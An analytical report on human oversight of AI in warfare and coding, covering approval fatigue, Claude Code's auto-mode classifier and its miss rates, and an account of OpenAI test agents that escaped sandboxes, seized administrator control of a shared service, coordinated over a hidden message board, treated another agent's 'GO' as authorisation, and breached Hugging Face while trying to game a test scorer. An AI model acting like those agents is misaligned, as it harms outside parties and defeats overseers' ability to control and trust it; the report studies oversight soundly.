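Governments have not agreed on what human control of weapons requires. The latest draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". People want this for different reasons, including safety, human dignity and the ability to hold someone responsible, and each suggests a different role for the person.

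Davidovic looks for a minimum that all these views share, and proposes that human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. She uses "explanation" in the everyday sense, meaning the factors we would mention first if someone asked why one building was hit and not another. This is a stricter test than causation. An officer's signature is a cause of the strike, because the strike would not have happened without it, but it may explain very little about the choice of target. The data that identified the target usually explains much more. Davidovic concludes that human judgement does not meet the minimum if an agent made the important judgements about that data.

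One objection is that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they developed and tested the agent. Negotiators increasingly accept that control can take place before deployment, and the theory of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allows for control at a distance. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step. But an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans based on its memory may do things that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain. She argues that at some point human judgement is too far removed from the agent's actions to serve any of its intended purposes. She acknowledges that where this point lies remains one of the most important questions in the debate.

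The reply is convincing for an agent with an open-ended memory and a free choice of means, but less so for one that starts each task with an empty memory and chooses from a short list of tested sub-goals. The second agent's design would explain much more of what it does. Developers can therefore reduce the distance by restricting an agent in these ways, although they would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive. Monitoring during the operation is harder to arrange. Davidovic thinks only another AI system could keep up with such an agent, in which case people would be judging the monitor's performance rather than the evidence about targets.

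The other objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers it with an example. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out that video footage supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who turns out months later to be innocent. She wrote and submitted the papers, but that explains little about why she charged an innocent man. The main explanation is what the officer chose to include and leave out.

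The prosecutor has the power to refuse, and nothing in the example suggests that she is tired, careless or dishonest. Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, she lacks only access to the facts, and she cannot tell from the file that she lacks it. A commander who receives a fused picture from an agent could be in the same position.

However, the example does not prove everything Davidovic needs. The police officer is also a person, so a human judgement still explains the wrongful charge, though not the prosecutor's. The example also depends on the omission of a decisive fact. If the officer had passed on everything relevant and the prosecutor had weighed it, her judgement would explain the charge, even though someone else compiled the file. In the same way, an agent that selects evidence well leaves the commander with a real decision to make, but the commander cannot tell from the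 picture alone whether the agent has done so.

### How an agent differs from human staff

Commanders have always made decisions using evidence that others selected. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, says "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers" and describes officers who did not mention how uncertain their reports were or ask where the data came from. If relying on other people's selections by itself made a commander's judgement meaningless, few commanders in modern wars would have exercised meaningful judgement. Davidovic's argument therefore depends on what changes when an AI agent selects the evidence.

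One change is that the commander questions an agent instead of a human analyst about how the evidence was selected. A human analyst can say which reports she discarded, why she trusts an informant and what worries her about the conclusion. She may raise a doubt before anyone asks. An agent can answer the same questions fluently, but its answer is new text from the same model and may not describe how it made the selection. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

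Another difference is who is held responsible for an omission. An analyst who hides or ignores evidence may lose her job, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. An agent has no job to lose, so responsibility has to fall on the people who built, tested, bought or used it, and each of them can blame the others. An army could solve part of this problem by making one officer responsible for everything a particular agent leaves out, but that would be fair only if the officer had a realistic way of finding out about the omissions.

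It is less clear whether agents make evidence harder to check. They make it easier in one respect, because software can log every item the agent retrieved or discarded, while human staff keep no such record. Investigators can also run the agent again with one report changed to see whether the conclusion changes. The results would need careful interpretation, because language models' outputs are partly random and the agent's memory may have changed since the first run. An army uses an agent because there is more data than its staff can read, so the larger problem is that nobody will have time to read most of the log. A second team could rebuild the evidence for a small sample of targets from the raw sources, without seeing the agent's version. This would show how often important facts go missing, but it would not protect anyone outside the sample.

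Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. Her argument more strongly supports the narrower conclusion that a person's final approval is not enough to show that people controlled a strike. Her practical recommendations are close to this narrower conclusion. She considers a ban unrealistic and instead wants governments to rely less on human judgement as a safeguard, develop better tests for agents, and limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

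### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that AI helped to produce. The report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

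Four people familiar with the incident told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The boarding did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

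All of this comes from anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN. The reporters could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The accounts also differ on who selected the evidence, which matters for Davidovic's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the analyst asked a chatbot about the ship, and the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, so the system did at least some of the selecting. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave the chatbot this mixture, which means that a person selected the evidence and the system misread it. Neither account describes an agent pursuing a goal over many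 steps, so the case is only indirect evidence about the systems that Davidovic has in mind.

Several people could have stopped the report earlier. The analyst missed the error and had AI write up the conclusions in the usual format for intelligence reports. Officials treated the result like any other report. The familiar format probably made things worse, because it gave readers no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot had done part of the analysis. Shanahan had warned that AI could contribute to a report without its eventual readers knowing.

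Officials who still had the power to call off the boarding looked at the intelligence behind the report and stopped the operation. This supports the view that a human check late in the sequence can work. But Keating points out that CNN's account does not explain how they discovered the error. They may have followed a required procedure, or someone may have become suspicious, as Petrov did. Whether the check can be expected to work next time depends on which of these happened. A boarding also takes time to prepare, while an air strike minutes after a report might not leave enough time for a second look.

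According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, officials told CNN that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying these tools' output. Some said AI was putting pressure on analysts to work faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. One said chatbots had produced false information elsewhere in the intelligence community. These are impressions, and outsiders cannot calculate an error rate without knowing how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

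### DiNapoli's case for meaningful human control

One of CNN's sources complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, says the phrase "human in the loop" is part of the problem. DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop using it and to make meaningful human control the standard for AI used to develop, select and engage targets.

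DiNapoli argues that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering, but only on the loop if the process is managing speed and distance. The phrase also doesn't specify what the person must do, so it applies equally to someone who is awake and someone who is asleep. He gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that some critics consider the operator out of the loop.

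He also complains that the phrase draws attention away from design. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy attributed the collision to the crew's mistakes. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely.

DiNapoli also identifies a gap in the rules that affects data fusion. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, excludes systems that are not weapons. At an Army demonstration in 2020, a system called TITAN compiled data from various sources, Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. Together they covered much of the kill chain, but the directive applied to none of them because none was a weapon. DiNapoli finds no public rules for American systems that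 propose targets, unless they are part of a weapon.

To fill the gap, DiNapoli proposes that human control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. Three of the four earlier definitions he reviews also require that people be able to intervene. He leaves this out, partly because many countries already use automated defences that do not meet the requirement. In his view, people can also establish control through design and testing. In his example, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and shapes the list by setting the parameters. DiNapoli also requires understanding, because control without it can be an illusion.

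This standard covers power and access to the facts, two of the four conditions for meaningful oversight. It barely addresses whether the person is fit to judge or wants to do the job. Someone may also be able to understand a target but never use that ability. Applied strictly, the standard might prohibit more than DiNapoli intends. He says that the United States must use AI in targeting, but if Davidovic is right that nobody's intentions can explain what a data-fusion agent does, nobody has the understanding that DiNapoli's definition requires.

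### The case against human approval at machine speed

Hill and Gerras (2024), two US Army War College professors writing in a personal capacity, take the opposite position in an essay for the college's online journal, War Room. US policy assumes that people and machines together will make better decisions than either would alone. Hill and Gerras think this approach will fail in high-intensity war, because people who have to keep up with machines will make the whole system perform worse.

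Their explanation begins with a queue. Sensors and autonomous weapons will demand decisions faster than officers can make them, and every delay means that the next decision rests on older information. Military culture discourages giving up, and there is little help available when everyone is overloaded. Officers will therefore find ways to clear the queue:

- They may approve many recommendations as a single decision. They then know less about what they are approving, and a person who is officially in the loop is really only on it.
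- They may accept the system's recommendations without proper scrutiny.
- They may change its settings without permission, for example by shortening the summaries they receive or letting the machine handle more decisions alone.

Hill and Gerras compare this to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. They fall behind and hide chocolates in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and has the belt sped up. If failures in a military system were hidden, commanders could similarly conclude that the arrangement was working.

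Their main evidence from war concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One unnamed intelligence officer said of the targets, "You have another 36,000 waiting." Another described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". That officer had the formal power to refuse a target but little time to learn the facts or think about them. These accounts support the prediction that people will defer to the machine, but they do not show that decisions would improve without the people. According to Keating, there was evidence that Lavender made errors as much as 10% of the time, and with no reviewer, all of those errors would have passed.

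The argument also assumes that officers cannot take more time to decide. This is true when rockets are in the air, but an army sets its own pace for working through a list of planned targets. Reviewing 36,000 targets at 20 seconds each takes one person 200 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,000 hours, which is 25 working days for a team of 90. New targets would arrive in the meantime, so the army might need a larger team or a shorter list. The bottleneck would be partly the result of how many reviewers the army had assigned.

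Hill and Gerras would reply that an enemy will not wait. War Room introduces a podcast with them with the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." Nobody has yet tested this claim in a war between two armies that both rely heavily on such systems. But two of their colleagues at the college, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, draw on numerous wargames in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* to warn that machines may rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous. Boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report could have been such a decision.

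Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI system designed to consider risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person who only gets advice from AI. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. Officers might see the people on a machine's list in the same way, although the research did not examine this.

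But someone would still have to decide in advance how much risk to civilians the system should accept, and test whether it stayed within that limit. The proposal therefore relies on control through design and testing, which DiNapoli defends and Davidovic considers too remote for language-model agents. If she is right, taking the person out of the final decision would not restore human control. It would also prevent a late check like the one that kept US forces from boarding the Chinese ship.

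## Coding agents: what happens when a person must approve each action

Hill and Gerras predicted that people who cannot keep up with a machine will start accepting its recommendations without proper scrutiny. Coding agents are a good test of this prediction because developers may answer dozens of approval requests a day, and the software can count their answers. Some of the most detailed figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by the US company Anthropic. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands on the developer's computer and can hand parts of a task to other agents.

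### How Claude Code asks for permission

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, which can do anything from running a test to wiping a disk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, adds that Claude Code also needed permission to read files outside the folder where it started. The agent stopped and waited at each request, so a person had to approve almost every action that could do damage.

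Many users found ways to avoid approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, almost half of the command-line version's active users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. An organisation that relies on its developers to approve each action may therefore have much less oversight than it thinks.

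Auto mode replaces most of the approval requests with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action in the person's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take:

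- Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without review, as do those that match a narrow rule the user has written.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, on the grounds that developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier copies.
- The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the delegation of work to another agent.

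The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the first stage blocks the action, the model reasons about it at length before making the final decision. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

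The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might give a persuasive but wrong reason why an action is safe. The classifier therefore does not depend on a summary written by the agent, which removes one danger of pre-selected evidence. It also does not receive the results of earlier actions, which might contain a prompt injection (text planted in a file or web page to hijack an AI system). A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

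If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up, because the results are hidden. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from other sources, such as whether the agent is about to send code to a public or a private destination.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it cannot ask anyone, the process ends. The user can interrupt the agent or leave auto mode at any time.

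### One dangerous command among the safe ones

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

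The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person before and after 50 requests. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, unless the vendor placed the command at random. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. They may have failed to recognise the danger, trusted the agent, or been used to clicking "yes" in their normal work.

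Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. It suggests that many of them click without reading, while acknowledging that most requests are probably safe. The 97% proves nothing by itself. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97%. In general:

approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d × m

Here d is the share of requests that are dangerous, f is the share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects, and m is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer approves. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer rejects 3% of the safe ones. The approval rate is then 96.9% if the reviewer catches every dangerous request and 97.0% if the reviewer misses them all. Dangerous requests are too rare for the approval rate to show how many of them the reviewer catches.

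The planted command solves this problem because the investigators know it is dangerous. For that request, d is 1, so the approval rate of 86.4% is also the miss rate.

But the experiment leaves f unknown, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in these sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The best evidence that auto mode is more selective than that is the 0.4% figure, which comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff.

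The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a customer database, but people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. The planted command replaced a request from the agent's own work, so it may have fitted the task badly. Real mistakes by an agent often look like reasonable next steps, which would make them harder for both people and the classifier to spot.

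Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It says business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The post gives totals but does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

Still, the gap is too wide for a modest bias to reverse it. At these rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one under manual approval for the same number to run. The comparison is with a typical reviewer, though. In its earlier engineering post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and in the August post it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

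Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, that alone would lower the auto mode percentage.

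Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models without any permission checks, so the result shows little about how much protection the classifier adds. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents this year, wanted more independent confirmation of these results.

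### Adding a person to the classifier

Another option is to use both reviewers and let either one block a command. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss 0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 9.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone.

The study's counts show that the real improvement would have been smaller. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with 116 for the classifier on its own. If the mistakes had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of those 116, so they did worse than usual on the commands that the classifier missed. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to anyone who reads them.

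When a person and a classifier both read the text of the same command, their checks are much less independent than those of the satellites and ground radars used for nuclear warning. A developer who knows something about the project that isn't in the command could still help, as Petrov's outside knowledge helped him.

The calculation also assumes that people would review actions the same way with a classifier as without one. They might look less carefully if they knew that software had already checked the command, or more carefully if they saw only the suspicious cases. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a detection rate of 89% would flag about 40 harmless actions and 9 dangerous ones. Nearly one in five of the requests reaching the person would then be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. The person could approve the harmless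 actions that had been flagged, but would never see the one dangerous action that the classifier missed.

### Why the classifier's miss rate varies from 11% to 81%

Two earlier tests found higher miss rates than the 11% in the tester study. Anthropic reported in its engineering post that the classifier let through 17% of a set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and found a miss rate of 81%.

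| Test | What made the action dangerous | Number of dangerous actions | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous command planted in a request | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, engineering post | Real agent went too far while trying to help | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Agent changed something outside an ambiguous instruction | 142 | 81% |

The 17% figure rests on only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

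In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The classifier has to infer how much a vague request was meant to permit, and a person who did not write the request could get that wrong too.

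Ji and colleagues designed their test around this difficulty. They wrote 128 routine maintenance requests in which the user's general aim was clear but the exact target or the extent of the work might not be. In one, a user wants to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the system also contains jobs with similar names that the agent must leave alone. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent made or attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe ones.

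The classifier never reviewed 51 of the 115 because they were edits to files inside the project. When the agent could not find the normal command for deleting an item, it sometimes opened the file that listed the items and removed the entry there. This had the same effect but passed through no gate, making it a real case of the missing gate in the storage example. Ji and colleagues emphasise that the agent was not trying to evade the check and simply used the available tool.

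The classifier allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed. It was poor at telling authorised targets from unauthorised ones, so making it stricter would not have been enough. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since they designed their tasks to be hard and placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They also used simulated tools and a single agent model. Another AI model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Anthropic has improved the classifier since April, partly in response to synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

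The three tests therefore measured different versions of the classifier on different kinds of danger. A team that gives an agent precise instructions and a separate copy of its code can reasonably expect results closer to those of the first two tests. The third test is more relevant to a team that asks an agent to tidy up shared servers.

A more attentive reviewer might still miss a harmful command, because the text of a command may not show what it will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. In one example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these instructions also delete the source code. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless task that used exactly the same command. Their system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, then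 shows an AI reviewer what changed. When it replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around the weakness that their system fixes, and they ran auto mode with other companies' models, so 62.7% is not a normal failure rate for the product. The comparison with the harmless twins is more informative. Their AI reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report on effects and 1.0% with it, and fewer dangerous commands did harm when it had the report. The reviewer was the same in both cases, so the better information improved its decisions. But the system cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, so it has to cut off network access during a trial run.

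### Plans, interruptions and the agent's own questions

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The difference could also arise because plans are wrong more often than commands, or because users sometimes reject a plan only to ask for a small change.

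There are still good reasons to expect users to make better decisions about plans than about permission requests. Users are well placed to judge whether a plan describes the work they want done. To judge a permission request, they have to understand the technical consequences of an action, often while busy with something else. With a plan, they also make one decision instead of 200, and they make it early enough to catch an instruction the agent misread.

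But approving a plan does not cover what the agent decides after something goes wrong. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A user could have approved a plan to upload the report without considering that fallback. Reviewing plans and reviewing actions catch different errors, so neither can replace the other.

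Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

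Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. In weapons terminology, these users have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the product had probably stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

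Users' reasons for interrupting Claude are only limited evidence that they are watching for danger. In 32% of cases they wanted to add missing technical information or correct something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically about a dangerous action.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. Most commonly, in 35% of its stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. In 11% it asks for approval before acting. These questions are useful because they involve the person when there is a decision to make, but the agent determines when that is. An agent that is confidently wrong about what the user meant has no reason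 to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would slow work down "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks the priority should be that people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The tester study supports the objection to approving everything, but it does not show that watching works better, because it did not measure how often people who only watch would notice a dangerous command in time. Most turns last under a minute, but the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by January, and a developer is unlikely to concentrate on the screen for that long.

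Intervening later is often good enough in programming, because most mistakes can be repaired. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions taken through its public API and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model classified the actions from limited context.

### Whether an AI reviewer's decision counts as human oversight

When auto mode allows a command, no person has decided on it. Davidovic expected AI systems to take over the monitoring of military agents because people could not keep up. This can also happen without the time pressure of war, as it has in coding. The agent waited as long as the developer wanted, but it made so many requests that the developer's answers became a weak check. OpenAI also uses AI models to monitor its own agents.

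One reply is that oversight remains human because people write the rules and handle the exceptions. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on autonomous weapons, similarly suggests understanding human control as command, with people giving directives in advance. An organisation can do something like this with auto mode by listing the servers and code repositories it trusts, adding actions that the classifier must always refuse, or switching the mode off for its staff.

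Anthropic, however, writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users do not have to add their own rules, so many projects probably rely on Anthropic's alone. The people who wrote these rules do not know which folder holds a company's only copy of its contracts. The classifier must also interpret the rules, and its mistakes about consent show that a sensible rule can fail when the classifier misreads it.

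The claim that people handle the exceptions is only partly true. Under auto mode, a person becomes involved when the agent requests help or the classifier keeps blocking it, but not when the classifier labels a dangerous command safe. The tester study had 116 such commands, and nobody would have reviewed them under auto mode.

The four conditions for meaningful oversight show what changes when the classifier replaces the user. A user who must approve each command can stop it, but sees little of what it will do and is often not fit to judge it. The user also wants the task finished, which can conflict with checking it properly. The classifier can also block commands, and it does not get tired. Its view of the facts is incomplete in a different way, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent, since both can run on the same model. At launch, the agent in auto mode could run on Claude Sonnet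 4.6, which the classifier also used. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents them from influencing its decision, but both can still misread an instruction in the same way.

The condition of intention is harder to apply to a classifier because, although its instructions are designed to prevent harm, nobody can hold it to account for a mistake. Responsibility lies with the people at Anthropic who design and test the classifier and the people at each organisation who decide where to use it. They have the power to change how it is designed and used, and the time to think about it. A study with planted commands gives them evidence they can act on, so judging a monitor's performance is a form of human control.

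Anthropic knows that about one in nine planted commands got past the classifier, but not which command will get past it in a particular company next week. That uncertainty may be acceptable when a developer can restore the previous version in a few minutes, but not when a command could delete the only copy of something, so Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally makes sense. In the study, however, people who read a request usually approved the dangerous command. For the advice to work, such requests must be rare enough for people to read them properly, and must show the likely effects as well as the command.

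## OpenAI's agents in 2026: actions that nobody was asked to approve

The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, but each of them was asked for approval and could have refused. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without asking anyone for approval. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model not intended for release drove most of the attack.

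The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep agents away from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it left out several safeguards included in the versions its customers use, among them an automated reviewer with a similar purpose to Claude Code's classifier. It relied on the sandbox to prevent an attack on another company, so it had no approval gate for one.

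### Warnings from May to July

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to a training run on 8 May. One agent's task required files from the internet, which it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents to supply it. Agents began to find such notes and write their own, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

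On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused the service to fail, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

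The on-call staff were humans on the loop, and the usual explanations for failure do not fit them well. They had received an alert and had a correct description of what the agents were doing. But they did not understand where it could lead, and that understanding is also part of having access to the relevant facts. Hacking may have looked normal to them during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that their authority may also have been unclear.

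Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report it wrote only that they "could have".

### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of the assignments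 on the board while it was active. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. But they had read a published description of the test and believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR interprets the attack as mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the ones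 the agents already had would have been enough.

OpenAI says the main cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Its account and METR's agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task. METR's account better explains why they continued for days after they could produce the flag, though OpenAI also mentions their mistaken belief about the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to investigate the scorer.

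Some agents stopped to ask each other, rather than a human, for permission. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face's real systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to approve the attack. Other agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

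### How long detection took

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. By then it had caught and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own network. On 20 July, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

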